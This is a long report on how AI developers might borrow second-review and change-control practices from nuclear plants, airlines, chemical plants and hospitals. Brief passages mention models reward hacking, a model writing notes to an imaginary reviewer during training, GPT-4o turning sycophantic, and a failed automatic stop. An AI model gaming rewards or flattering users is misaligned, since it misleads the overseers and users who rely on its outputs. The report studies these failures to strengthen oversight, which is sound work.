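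Even a complete procedure therefore doesn't determine the model's behavior. When it specifies the data, the code and every setting, the pipeline may still be able to produce many models that the planned test cannot tell apart. Recording the seed helps someone repeat the run, but nobody can tell from the seed how the model will treat a particular group of patients. The experiments used models from 2020 or earlier, most of them far simpler than today's language models. Developers have at least as much reason for caution with RL runs, as Anthropic found when a model began writing notes to an imaginary reviewer. The planner can still state which behaviors are required and how the team will test for them after training. D'Amour and colleagues recommend such tests wherever ordinary held-out scores don't guarantee the behavior.

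### Attempts to rebuild research from its description

Rebuilding work from its written description is a demanding test of whether the description is complete. A failed attempt doesn't prove that details were missing, since the original result may have been wrong or the person rebuilding the work may have made a mistake.

In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) tried to reproduce 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017 without looking at the original code. A paper generally counted as reproduced if Raff's own code confirmed at least 75% of its claims, and 162 papers (63.5%) passed. Papers that specified their hyperparameters were more likely to pass. Failures usually seemed to result from ambiguous language, a missing step, mathematics left for the reader to work out, or a seemingly minor setting that mattered a great deal.

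For 50 papers, Raff also wrote to the authors with questions. The attempt to reproduce the paper succeeded in 22 of the 26 cases where they replied and 1 of the 24 where they didn't. The simplest explanation is that the authors had the missing knowledge and could supply it in an email. But a reply may also have encouraged Raff to keep trying, and authors who answer questions may also write clearer papers. Raff made all the attempts, so the overall success rate partly reflects one person's skills.

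Another of Raff's findings suggests a risk in writing procedures as short checklists. Of the 57 papers that outlined their method in terse, high-level steps, 29 needed at least six readings before Raff could implement them, compared with 22 of the 79 papers that had no such outline. When the steps were terse, the reader often had to look elsewhere in the paper for the details.

Since then, researchers have increasingly published their code, which can supply details missing from the text. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to examine 56,800 papers from five leading conferences. Among experimental papers, the share with both open code and open data rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. Only 1.7% of the 2024 papers documented all seven items the team looked for, including hardware, software versions and experimental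 setup. The team estimates that 64% of the 2024 papers are reproducible, up from 28% ten years earlier. This estimate is rough because they did not test the papers and took their success rates from an earlier study of only 22 papers.

Several of the conferences had introduced reproducibility checklists for authors. Coakley and colleagues compared how fast documentation of seven items was improving at five conferences before and after the checklists were introduced. Improvement was faster afterwards in 15 of the 35 comparisons, no better than chance. The clearest exception was the description of hardware, which improved faster at every conference. A checklist alone will probably not do much to fix a developer's vague procedures.

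More recent studies have given the rebuilding work to AI agents. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, chose 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference and fixed in advance one result to reproduce from each, how close the agent had to get, and how much computing it could use. Four agents then tried every paper once. The best success rates were:

- 41% where the authors had released their code, data and trained model
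- 27% where the agent had to train the model itself
- 15% where the authors had released no code, so the agent had to write it from the paper

The groups contained different papers, so the papers without code may also have been harder for other reasons. The researchers left out the Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, and stronger agents would probably have done better. Preparing the test also produced evidence that doesn't depend on the agents. The researchers could take the computing requirement directly from the text for only 20 of the 100 papers. For seven papers, a setting in the released files contradicted the paper. A reviewer with both documents could notice such a conflict but would still have to ask the authors which value they meant.

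In 76 of the 400 attempts, the agent followed the method faithfully but got a result too far from the published one. Salunkhe and colleagues could not tell whether the agents had made subtle errors or the results vary with the seed and the hardware. A stated range of normal results would have made these cases much easier to judge.

*ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gathered 7,553 problems that users had reported while trying to reproduce 1,149 machine-learning papers. The largest category was "silent wrong setup", which made up 52% to 59% of the reports, depending on the conference. In these cases, the released files don't match the paper's intended configuration, data or evaluation, even if the program runs without an error. The reports cover only problems that users noticed, but they suggest that a successful start is weak evidence of a correct configuration.

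Different readers can also reach different results from the same description. At a 2026 Hugging Face event, 1,221 participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 ICML conference papers. *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, by Abid, reports that independent teams got conflicting results for 242 of the papers. An automatic judge did the scoring, and some of the conflicts probably came from missing files or smaller-scale tests.

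*Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (2026) isolates the effect of ambiguity more clearly, though in astronomy rather than machine learning. Of 13 *Nature* papers, 11 were ambiguous enough that the analysis could be reproduced in more than one way. For one paper, the researchers ran twelve versions of the analysis and got distances from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs. Only one version matched the published value of about 2.70. In the social sciences, *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026) reports that agents reproduced a large share of published results without the original code, and that many of the remaining differences arose because the papers left out details.

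A company's internal procedures differ from papers in two ways. A reviewer inside the company can usually open the code and talk to the planner, which removes two of the biggest obstacles in these studies. But a planner may spend only an hour writing a procedure for colleagues, far less than the months authors spend writing a paper for strangers. Developers have published little evidence on which difference matters more.

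### Rewriting one instruction

The instruction "Run the evaluation offline on the latest checkpoint" leaves several details unclear. "Latest" could mean the most recently saved checkpoint or the last one that passed the team's checks, and the answer may change overnight if training is still running. "Offline" could mean without an internet connection, but engineers also use it to mean testing a model on stored data instead of on live users. A colleague who understood it that way could leave the internet connected and still think they had followed the instruction. The instruction also doesn't specify which version of the evaluation to run or how many attempts to make.

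The table gives a rewritten version, with an invented fault that a reviewer could now find in each part.

| Part | Rewritten instruction | Fault that a reviewer could find |
|---|---|---|
| Exact identifier | Evaluate checkpoint 4200 of run 31 (file fingerprint 9f3c) on version 2.3 of the coding test: 500 tasks, one attempt each, settings file 7. | The training log shows that the team rejected this checkpoint because of reward hacking. |
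| Required state | The sandbox has no connection to any outside address, including the package server. | Forty tasks need a package from that server. |
| Test of that state | Before the first task and after every restart, try to reach the package server and our own outside test server from the sandbox. Both attempts must fail. Repeat from an ordinary machine, where both must succeed. | The script tries only the servers' names, and a program could still connect by numerical address. |
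| Owner | Dana runs the test, saves its output and starts the evaluation. Sam takes over at 18:00. | Sam's account has no permission to stop the job. |
| Stopping rule | Stop if any connection succeeds or the network log stops recording, and in any case after 12 hours. | The same evaluation took 15 hours last time. |
| Expected result | The model solves 58% to 66% of the tasks. If the score is outside this range, read 20 transcripts before reporting it. | The range comes from a checkpoint that could use the package server. |

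The file fingerprint is a short code computed from the file's contents, so it will almost certainly change if someone replaces the file. Repeating the connection test from an ordinary machine matters because a broken script would also fail to connect, so the sandbox would look isolated even if it wasn't. The settings file should include the defaults, or the first gap will remain.

Two of the faults in the table could combine to give a misleading result. The previous checkpoint solved 62% of the tasks, and with 500 tasks, chance alone could move a score about 4 percentage points in either direction. If the new checkpoint is as good as the old one and would normally solve 62% of the 40 tasks that need a package, it would lose about 25 correct answers when the package server was cut off, and its score would fall to 57%. The team might then report that the model had become worse at coding. If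 they had an expected range to compare the score with, they would read the transcripts and probably find the missing packages, unless the reviewer had already noticed the conflict.

The longer version takes more time to write and review, and each added detail is another thing the planner can get wrong. Teams that often run the same evaluation can reuse most of the text, which saves time but makes it easy to leave in an old checkpoint number. Comparing the fingerprint with the file on the machine would catch that mistake.

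### What exploratory research can settle in advance

Researchers may reasonably object that they cannot describe their work this precisely. They often start a run to find out what to try next, so tomorrow's learning rate may depend on today's results. One of Raff's successful reproductions took four and a half years of intermittent work, which nobody could have planned step by step. If a company required complete instructions for such work, researchers would either wait for new approval after every small change or write a plan they expected to abandon.

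The objection is convincing about methods but much less so about limits. A team that doesn't know which learning rates it will try can still decide how much computing it may use, which data and networks the model may reach, who can extend those limits, and what will end the experiment. RECLAIM works roughly this way. The agents chose their own route to each result, but the researchers fixed the target, the acceptable margin and the computing budget beforehand. The budget rarely limited the agents, since unsuccessful attempts used only 29% of it on average.

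Limits on access and spending are the easiest for a reviewer to judge, because the team controls them directly and the reviewer doesn't need to predict what the research will find. Stopping rules are harder because the planner has to imagine how an experiment could go wrong and may guess badly, as in the invented RL run. A team can partly protect itself by pausing at fixed intervals, say every 500 steps, so that someone reads a sample of the model's output even if every measurement looks normal. The researchers can make ordinary changes to the learning rate without another review, but go back to the reviewer if they want to connect the model to a new network or exceed the computing budget.

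## How do nuclear power, aviation and other safety-critical industries organise a second review?

US nuclear plants generally let engineers make ordinary changes on their own authority, but the company must ask the regulator before making a change that would cross a stated limit. Airlines, chemical plants and NASA organise their reviews differently. Some of these practices are required by law, while others are voluntary standards or advice. The reviewer's independence from the work also varies a good deal.

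### Nuclear designs and later changes

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires plants to check the design of equipment that matters for safety. *Design Control* (Lara, Tifft and colleagues), a handbook for NRC inspectors, reprints the rule, Criterion III of a regulation known as Appendix B. The checker may hold a design review, repeat a calculation by an alternative or simpler method, or run a test. If a test is the only check on a feature, a prototype must pass it under the worst conditions the design allows for. The checker must not have produced the original design but may work for the same organisation.

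Criterion III also covers design changes, including those that engineers make on site. Changes need checks comparable to those the original design received, and the organisation responsible for that design normally has to approve them. Where several organisations contribute to one design, they need agreed procedures for reviewing, approving and revising the documents that cover how their parts fit together.

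*10 C.F.R. Appendix B to Part 50* also requires instructions for important work to include acceptance criteria, which give the checker a written standard to compare the result with. Quality-assurance staff must have enough independence from cost and schedule to raise safety problems, and direct access to the managers who can act on them. These provisions do not give the engineer who checks a calculation a personal veto.

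Once a plant has its operating licence, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes, tests, and experiments*, usually known as 50.59, governs what the company may alter without permission. The reference point is the plant's final safety analysis report, which describes its equipment, its procedures and the accidents that engineers have analysed. The company needs the NRC's approval first if a change affects the technical specifications in the licence or meets any of eight criteria, which fall into five groups:

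- More than a minimal increase in the frequency or the consequences of an accident already analysed
- More than a minimal increase in the likelihood or the consequences of a malfunction in important safety equipment
- The possibility of a new type of accident, or of a malfunction with a new result
- A design limit exceeded or altered for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material
- A departure from the method of analysis on which the safety report relies

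Plant engineers first screen the proposal to decide whether it affects anything the safety report relies on. If it does, they write an evaluation against the eight criteria. The NRC's guidance for its inspectors, *10 CFR 50.59 Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001), also separates changes that need a recorded evaluation from those that need approval in advance. The rule applies to written procedures as well as equipment, and to experiments that would take the plant outside the conditions already analysed.

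The company must keep its written reasons for deciding that a change didn't need approval, and must send the NRC a summary of such changes at least every 24 months. It compares each new proposal with the plant as earlier changes have left it.

The rule itself doesn't require a second engineer. The company that wants the change decides whether it needs outside approval, and a wrong decision could stand for a long time before an inspector questions it.

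### Checking the position of a valve

A well-designed plant can still be unsafe if somebody leaves the wrong valve open. The Department of Energy's *Guide to Good Practices for Independent Verification* (1993) advises the contractors who run the department's facilities, some of them nuclear, on how to catch such errors. In independent verification, a second qualified person checks that a component is in the required position. The two people should work apart in time and distance. For example, the operator closes the valve and leaves, and the verifier arrives later with the procedure, reads the label and checks the valve.

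Watching the operator would be easier but less reliable. An operator who misreads a label will confidently close the wrong valve, and a verifier who is watching will naturally assume it was the right one. A primed check has much the same weakness.

Some actions cannot wait for a later check. A jumper, a temporary wire that bypasses part of a circuit, could immediately shut down critical equipment if someone attaches it in the wrong place. For these jobs the guide describes concurrent dual verification, in which both people identify the component separately and agree on the action, and the verifier watches the operator carry it out. This check is less independent than a later one, but it can catch a mistake before it does damage.

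Independent verification is for times when someone could easily have disturbed important equipment, such as when it is taken out of service, returned to service or temporarily modified. If one of a safety system's two pumps is taken out for maintenance, the verifier confirms that nobody has accidentally disconnected the other. A component may be exempt if its position does not affect the system or if an operator would notice an error immediately. An indicator light showing a valve's position is not enough for an exemption. If a check would expose the verifier to significant radiation, the facility should use another method, such as reading instruments from a distance.

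### Aircraft maintenance and software

US airlines must list in their manuals every maintenance job that could endanger a flight if a mechanic did it badly or used the wrong parts. The industry calls these jobs required inspection items, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, and Alterations* requires a separate inspection of each one. The inspector must not have done the work, must have the right certificate, training and authorisation, and must be under the control of an inspection unit at the time. The manual sets the standards and limits for accepting or rejecting the job. It must also cover the reinspection of corrected work and inspections interrupted by a shift change. The airline's records must identify who approved the work.

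Only a supervisor in the inspection unit or a manager with overall responsibility for both inspection and maintenance can overrule the inspector. A maintenance supervisor therefore cannot overrule the inspector to release a late aircraft. The inspector's independence is still limited, because the manager over both units presumably also wants the aircraft back in service.

The same regulation also guards against repeated mistakes. If one engine of a twin-engine aircraft fails far from an airport, the aircraft depends on the other, so a mechanic who makes the same error on both could cause both to fail. Airlines that fly such routes must normally avoid working on two similar critical systems during the same maintenance visit. If they can't avoid it, they must use different technicians or have a second qualified person directly supervise the one who does both. A qualified person then tests the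 systems on the ground. Splitting the work limits the damage from a misunderstanding even if nobody notices it.

Manufacturers usually follow DO-178C, a standard from the US body RTCA, for software on board aircraft. Aviation regulators accept it as one way to show that software is fit for certification, though a manufacturer may propose another. It has five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure would not affect safety. Level A has 71 objectives, and the manufacturer must meet 30 of them "with independence". Level C has 62 objectives, including 5 that the manufacturer must meet with independence.

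Independence in DO-178C mostly means that someone other than the developer of an item verifies it, or that a tool does an equivalent check. The verifier works from the written requirements, the design, the code and the test results. Quality-assurance staff must be separate from the developers and must also have the authority to have problems corrected. The regulator can refuse certification.

### Chemical plants

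The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* is meant to prevent catastrophic releases from plants that hold large quantities of dangerous chemicals. Two of its requirements concern changes and restarts.

The first is management of change. A company needs a written procedure for changing its chemicals, technology, equipment or operating instructions, except for a "replacement in kind", such as a new valve that meets the same specification. Before making a change, the company has to address its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any revisions to the operating instructions, how long it will last, and who must authorise it. The duration matters because a temporary repair can easily become permanent. The company must also tell the affected workers about the change before the equipment starts up again.

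The second is a pre-startup safety review, done before dangerous chemicals enter a new or significantly modified process. As EHSO, a workplace safety website, summarises the rule, reviewers confirm that the equipment matches its design specifications, that adequate procedures are in place and that operators have finished their training. A new facility must also have resolved the recommendations of its hazard analysis, and a modified one must have met the management-of-change requirements. OSHA's guidance lists complete written information on the chemicals, technology and equipment among the resources these reviewers need.

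Neither requirement specifies an independent reviewer, so the people who built a system could also approve its start. The protection comes mainly from the timing, because an error found before the chemicals arrive usually only needs to be repaired.

### Matching independence to the stakes

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as a controller that shuts off an overheating furnace. Companies follow it voluntarily unless a regulator or a contract requires it. Before anyone is exposed to the hazard, an assessor must judge whether the system provides the necessary safety, and can recommend acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection.

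The assessor's distance from the project depends on the system's safety integrity level, which runs from 1 to 4 as the required reliability rises. For the design and construction of the system, the minimum is:

- *Level 1:* an independent person
- *Level 2:* an independent person or department
- *Level 3:* an independent department or organisation
- *Level 4:* an independent organisation

At levels 2 and 3, the more independent of the two assessors is appropriate if the team has not built anything similar, or if the design is unusually complex or uses new technology.

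For its most important missions, NASA has an independent verification and validation programme whose reviewers examine software throughout development. They make their own technical judgements, and the programme has its own management and funding, as the committee on the Space Shuttle's software had asked. The project must give the reviewers access to its source code and documents, respond to the problems they raise and track each one until it is closed. The reviewers can take a dispute to the agency's safety office, but mission management decides whether to launch.

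| Practice and its standing | Trigger | Independence | Object checked | Power to stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear design verification (law) | New or changed design | Not the original designer; may be a colleague | Calculations, drawings, specifications | No personal veto; quality staff can go to senior management |
| Nuclear change evaluation, 50.59 (law) | Change to the plant or procedures, or an unanalysed test | Company judges its own proposal unless a criterion sends it to the NRC | Effect on the analysed accidents and limits | NRC must approve first if any criterion is met |
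| Independent verification (Department of Energy advice) | Equipment moved, removed or returned to service | Second person, apart in time and distance | Actual position of the component | Verifier reports the problem to a supervisor |
| Required inspection (law) | Maintenance that could endanger a flight | Separate inspection unit within the airline | Finished work, against written limits | Inspector can reject; few managers can overrule |
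| DO-178C (accepted standard) | New or changed aircraft software | Not the item's developer, for selected objectives | Requirements, code, tests | Quality staff can require correction; regulator can refuse certification |
| Management of change (law) | Any change except a replacement in kind | None specified | Reasons for the change and its effects | Whoever the company requires to authorise it |
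| Pre-startup safety review (law) | New or significantly modified process | None specified | Equipment, procedures, training | Chemicals cannot enter until the review is complete |
| IEC 61508 assessment (voluntary standard) | Development or change of a safety system | Person, department or organisation, by stakes | Whether the system achieves the required safety | Assessor can recommend rejection |
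| NASA's programme (agency rule) | High-priority mission | Separate management and budget | Software and its documents during development | No veto; project must answer findings |

### What is known about the results

A legal requirement is not evidence of how many errors companies catch by following it. The Department of Energy cites industry experience that double-checking reduces accidental shutdowns and similar events, but gives no figures. It also reasons that two operators are unlikely to make the same mistake independently, but this reasoning applies only if their mistakes are independent.

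Errors can persist in nuclear plants decades after a requirement is introduced to prevent them. Appendix B dates from 1970, according to *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), by the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. Yet Lara and colleagues report that inspections in the early to mid-1990s found broad weaknesses in how some plants controlled their designs, including safety reports that did not match the plants or their operating procedures. Nobody knows how many more discrepancies there would have been without Appendix B, but outside inspectors found some that the companies had missed.

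A good safety record would not prove that second reviews work. Safety margins can shrink without anyone noticing, a plant's performance indicators don't always reveal a poor design, and emergency equipment may sit unused for years with a fault in it. In aviation, inspections are only one of many precautions, and no comparable airline operates without them, so their effect is hard to isolate.

US airlines must monitor whether their inspection programmes work and correct any weaknesses. For twin-engine aircraft on the longest routes, the regulation requires an airline to look for common causes across its operations if engines shut down in flight more than 0.02 times per 1,000 engine hours, or about once in 50,000 hours. This monitoring covers the whole system, so it can't isolate what the inspectors contributed. Hospitals, which double-check some drugs and radiotherapy doses, have measured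 the second check more directly.

### Which practices suit AI development

All these industries have an advantage over AI developers because their reviewers usually compare the work with a stable design, a list of known failures and written acceptance criteria. An AI developer may change its data, environments and reward between runs, and may discover a new kind of misbehavior only after training has produced it.

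The eight nuclear criteria depend heavily on those conditions. An engineer can't say whether a new reward causes "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency of some failure if nobody has thought of the failure or estimated its frequency. The NRC proposed in July 2026 to let plants use calculated risk for part of this judgement, which would increase this dependence. According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a change would have to add less than 5 in 10 million to the yearly chance of damage to a reactor's core and keep the total below 1 in 10,000.

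AI developers cannot calculate anything comparable for most training runs, but the limit on total risk is still instructive. Even if the plant had started with no risk, 200 changes of the largest permitted size would reach that limit. Judging each change separately can miss their combined effect, as OpenAI found when several apparently beneficial changes made GPT-4o sycophantic. A developer could therefore review the combined configuration at fixed intervals and compare it with the last version reviewed as a whole.

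DO-178C also transfers only in part. An aircraft engineer can trace a piece of code to the requirement it serves, whereas nobody can do this for each of a model's billions of parameters. The ordinary software around the model, such as a sandbox, a reward calculation or an emergency stop, can still have written requirements, and someone other than its developer can test it against them. An assessment in the style of IEC 61508 could cover a requirement such as "halt the run within one minute of an alarm". That would be an obvious place to begin, because OpenAI's automatic stop failed in September 2026.

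Required inspections could work for a short list of AI jobs with clear limits, such as sealing a network or removing the chain of thought from the reward calculation. Without such limits, an inspector's power to reject work is harder to transfer from aviation to AI. An aircraft inspector can point to a measurement outside the permitted range, but OpenAI's testers had only a feeling that GPT-4o was slightly off. A developer could still let testers delay a release for more tests, but it would have to accept some unnecessary delays.

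AI developers who follow the reasoning in IEC 61508 would have reason to make reviewers more independent of planners when the work is novel. Similarly, the NRC's proposal would let companies choose simpler quality rules than Appendix B, but only for repeat plants whose safety equipment has not changed from the first one. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) reports that the NRC expects the full package of changes to save up to $1.86 billion. The advisory committee suggested that the NRC reconsider the restriction to repeat plants, so experts do not fully agree on how much extra checking a new design needs. A frontier training run is usually more like a first plant than a repeat one. Its reviewers will also know less about what to look for, so the extra independence may achieve less than it would in a mature industry.

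Change control needs much less knowledge of how a system can fail, but it does need a record of the last approved procedure and configuration so that reviewers can tell what has changed. With that record, OSHA's questions would make sense even in exploratory work. For example, before Anthropic's engineers removed the workaround that had been hiding a compiler bug, a reviewer could have asked for the technical basis for removing it.

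Developers would have to decide what counts as a replacement in kind. Swapping a broken processor for an identical one probably qualifies, but switching to a different RL library does not, even with the same hyperparameters, because results can vary so much between libraries. New RL environments are harder to handle because a developer may add them every day, and a full review of each would be slow. The developer could approve a class of them in advance, such as those with an already approved grader and no network access, and review only the exceptions.

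Checking the system's state before the start is the easiest practice to borrow, because it requires a stated condition and a test for it but no theory of how the model will behave. Applied to a sandbox, the Department of Energy's advice suggests that one engineer should seal it and another, who did not watch the first, should test it later from a separate session. A dashboard that shows "network off" is useful, like the indicator light on a valve, but someone still needs to try the connection.

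Concurrent verification fits irreversible actions, such as deleting the only copy of a checkpoint or publishing a model's parameters. Two engineers would each identify the file, agree on the action and then carry it out together.

Two other practices work without a stable design. Anthropic and Irregular could have agreed in writing which of them would test the isolation, much as Appendix B requires of organisations that share a design. Developers could also borrow the airlines' rule about pairs of similar systems. It would be safer for different engineers to set up the block on internet access and the alarm that should detect a breach, because if one engineer sets up both, a single misunderstanding may disable both.

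A second check of every setting would be impractical for any developer, and the Department of Energy's exemptions offer a reasonable way to choose which settings to check. A wrong file path that stops the program within a minute needs no verifier, because the planner will find it immediately. But a verifier needs to check whether the reward calculation has access to the chain of thought, because the run would continue normally with that error and nothing on the screen would look wrong.

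## Does a second check catch more errors than one careful person?

In experiments, two people usually find more planted errors than one, though the gain varies widely. The benefit has been much harder to find on hospital wards, where double checks are routine. This is partly because researchers have measured three different outcomes: the errors that checkers detect, the errors that get past them into use, and the resulting harm. Most of the evidence concerns detection, and very little concerns harm. Better detection may not mean less harm, since someone still has to act on the warning and many missed errors do no damage.

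### Double checks of medicines

In many hospitals, nurses must have a colleague check certain drugs before giving them. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found 13 studies of this practice, only three of them good. One of the three linked double checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third only recorded how often nurses carried out the check. None of the 13 studies measured harm, and only three of the 13 reported whether the second nurse worked independently or already knew the first nurse's answer (a primed check). Koyama and colleagues concluded that there was not enough evidence to tell whether double checking works.

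The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), which advises hospitals on drug safety, thought the review would discourage a useful practice. ISMP's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* argues that both of the good studies that compared error rates favoured double checking, and that all seven comparative studies pointed the same way. The two sides disagreed partly because ISMP counted the direction of each result, whereas the review gave weight to statistical significance. Five of the seven studies were of poor or fair quality, so their agreement is weak evidence. But ISMP was also defending a narrower practice. It recommends independent checks for a few especially dangerous drugs, whereas more than half of the reviewed studies covered every type of drug.

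The disagreement about the good studies seems to be about one trial. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) tested 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses on a simulated patient, with errors planted in the drugs. Every pair told to double-check noticed a wrong vial, compared with 54% of the pairs told to use a single check. A wrong dose was much harder to catch, because the nurses could find it only by working from the patient's weight. Two of the 22 single-checking pairs caught it. Seven of the 21 double-checking pairs did, so two-thirds of them still missed it. If double checks made no difference, a gap that large would still arise by chance about 7% of the time. A reader who insists on the usual 5% threshold will call this no effect, although the double-checking pairs caught the wrong dose more than three times as often.

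Some published figures are much higher. ISMP's *Independent Double Checks* reports that double checks catch up to 95% of errors, which would cut an error rate of 10% to 0.5%. The 95% figure comes from pharmacy research, including an experiment in which researchers planted errors in drug carts and sample orders. The same article also reports far lower figures, such as 58% for errors in anaesthesia. A pharmacist comparing a finished product with an order has an easier job than a nurse who must notice that a plausible dose is wrong for one patient.

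Simulations measure how many errors a check detects, but finding out how many reach patients requires studies on hospital wards, and few of these have had a proper comparison group. *Double checking the administration of medicines* (Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara, 2012) found only one controlled trial in a working hospital, from 1992. Two wards for elderly patients in Australia switched between using one nurse and two after 23 weeks, and a third used two nurses throughout. The error rate was 2.98 per 1,000 doses with one nurse and 2.12 with two. The second nurse added 17.1 hours of nursing time per 1,000 doses, or about 20 hours for each error avoided. The trial had only three wards, and the researchers could not tell whether patients were better off.

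A larger study by Johanna Westbrook's team at a children's hospital in Sydney gave a less encouraging result. Westbrook (2026), *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, uses it as evidence for ending compulsory double checks. Observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. A reviewer who did not know which doses had received a second check then compared the observers' notes with the patients' charts. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of the doses and explained in detail how to do one. Nurses did an independent check for 36 of these doses, or 1%. They did a primed check for 92.5%, and an incomplete check or none for the rest.

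Where policy required a second check, the error rate was 72 per 100 doses with one and 71 without. The count included departures from hospital policy and manufacturers' instructions, so most errors were far less serious than the word suggests. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and wards, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the data were compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to a 21% increase. The comparison is imprecise because only 231 of the doses lacked a complete check. It also provides almost no evidence about independent checks, because the nurses hardly ever did them.

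The results were better where nurses could choose whether to get a second check. They asked for one on 416 of the 1,577 doses that did not require it, and the error rate was 29 per 100 for those doses and 37 per 100 for the others. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask. They may have been good at sensing when they needed help, or the doses they asked to have checked may have differed in some way the researchers didn't record. The checks weren't assigned at random, so we can't tell which from this study.

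Westbrook's team then tested independent checks in a randomised simulation published in March 2026. In 41 two-hour sessions, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs. Each pair gave drugs with single checks and with independent double checks, in random order, and the team planted errors among the 1,160 doses. Single checks caught 66.3% of the errors and independent double checks caught 77.7%, so the share missed fell from about 34% to 22%. It would have fallen to about 11% if the second nurse's misses had been unrelated to the first's. After adjustment, the detection rate was 11% higher with double checks (95% confidence interval 1% to 21%).

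Only nurses with at least five years' experience caught more errors with double checks, 83% compared with 63% with single checks. Less experienced nurses caught 67% with double checks and 73% with single checks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They did worse as the first of two checkers than when they worked alone, possibly because they expected a colleague to catch what they missed. Splitting a sample this small by experience can exaggerate a difference, so I would give the overall result more weight than either group's.

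Double checks also took about five minutes longer for each set of drugs, and the nurses said that truly independent checks were not feasible on a busy ward. In the 2026 article, Westbrook writes that nurses were 10% less likely to detect planted errors in pairs than alone. That figure describes the drop in each nurse's individual performance, and the two nurses together still found more errors than one did.

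Evidence on harm comes mainly from a US children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring double checks for high-risk drugs. Leah Konwinski and colleagues followed 37,968 doses over 40 months and found no significant change in reported drug errors, deaths or length of stay. Double checks took 9.7 minutes on average and single checks took 1.9. Staff can report only the errors they notice, and they may notice fewer when fewer people check. Deaths in intensive care depend mostly on how ill the patients are, so a small effect of drug errors on deaths would be very hard to detect. Better evidence may come from a five-year British programme described by NIHR (2025), a public funder of health research. It includes a trial that will reduce double checks in some groups before others and compare the costs and results.

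### Physicists' reviews of radiotherapy plans

Radiotherapy is closer to AI work because, before the first treatment, a physicist reviews a detailed plan that somebody else wrote. The plan specifies the dose, the area to treat and the direction of the beams.

Ford, Terezakis and colleagues (2012), in *Quality control quantification (QCQ)*, reviewed 4,407 incidents reported by staff at two university clinics, none of which had harmed a patient. For each of the 292 potentially serious incidents, they asked which of 15 common checks could have detected it. The physicist's review could have detected 63% of them, and no other single check reached 50%. Seven checks together could have detected 97%, and adding more did not raise that figure.

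These percentages are the share of errors the checks could have found. Later papers sometimes treat them as the share reviewers did find, which is much lower. In *The effectiveness of pretreatment physics plan review for detecting errors*, Gopan, Zeng and colleagues (2016) studied 356 potentially serious near misses that began before the physicist's review at one institution. The review could have caught 180 of them. Of those, 125 went through the review, and physicists caught 47, or 38%. If physicists had caught the same share of all 180, the review would have caught about 19% of the 356 near misses.

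Incident reports can make a review look worse than it is, because a physicist who quietly corrects a mistake may never report it, or better than it is, because errors that nobody notices are never recorded. Planting known errors avoids both problems. Gopan, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans*, put 17 errors into six mock charts and gave them to eight physicists, who detected 67% of the errors. The detection rate was 92% for a planned dose that differed from the prescription, but nobody noticed when the plan used the wrong set of CT images, an error that would have made much of the other checking pointless.

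Reviewers who know they are being tested may also be more alert than usual. Talcott, Lincoln and Kelly (2020), in *A blinded, prospective study of error detection during physician chart rounds*, tried to avoid this by secretly adding 20 faulty plans to the regular meetings where doctors in their department review each other's cases. The doctors missed 45% of the errors. Some of them found out about the study while it was running, and the detection rate rose from 33% in the first five weeks to 73% in the last four. Practice could explain part of the rise, but the rise is still a good reason to be careful with detection rates from announced tests.

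A checklist may help reviewers find more errors. In *Development and validation of a checklist* (Nealon, Court and colleagues, 2022), eight physicists reviewed plans from an automated system and found 27 of 40 planted errors (68%). Two weeks later, with a 90-item checklist, they found 35 of 40 in a new set (88%), but they had also had more practice by then. A second experiment avoided that problem by giving a shorter checklist to only some of the trainees. Those with the list found 70% of the errors and those without it 53%, but the groups were too small to rule out chance. In both experiments, the planted errors and many of the checklist items came from the same analysis of how the system could fail. A checklist will probably help less with faults that its author didn't foresee.

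The wording of a checklist also matters. In a Canadian simulation that Alsulami and colleagues describe, nurses checked infusion pumps with either an old checklist or a new one with a specific instruction to check the patient's identity. They caught 3 of 20 identity errors with the old list and 16 of 20 with the new one. The new list made no significant difference to how many pump programming errors they caught.

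The study most like a review of AI settings is *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors* (Court, Douglas and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used software that generates a radiotherapy plan from a few values a user types in. They created plans for 20 prostate patients and entered wrong values for five of them. Some had a dose of 66 gray instead of 60. Others had the wrong margin, the extra tissue around the target that the beams also cover in case the target moves. Five physicists then reviewed the finished plans with the clinic's written standard, but without the form on which the user had entered the values.

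The physicists caught 80% of the wrong doses and never questioned a correct one. Two of them didn't check the margins at all. The other three flagged every wrong margin, but they also flagged between 6 and 14 of the 16 correct ones, so their warnings were of little use. Measuring a margin of a few millimetres around an irregular shape is difficult, and different programs draw it slightly differently. In half of the cases, the researchers had included "StandardMargin" or "NonStandardMargin" in the label of the treatment area, but even this did not help.

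The plan with the wrong margins also met its dose targets, because the software measured the dose over the area those margins defined. Over the correct area, the dose to the prostate target fell below the required minimum. The percentages are rough because they come from five reviewers at one institution and five faulty plans. Still, the difference between values that reviewers can compare with a written standard and values they have to reconstruct is large enough to take seriously.

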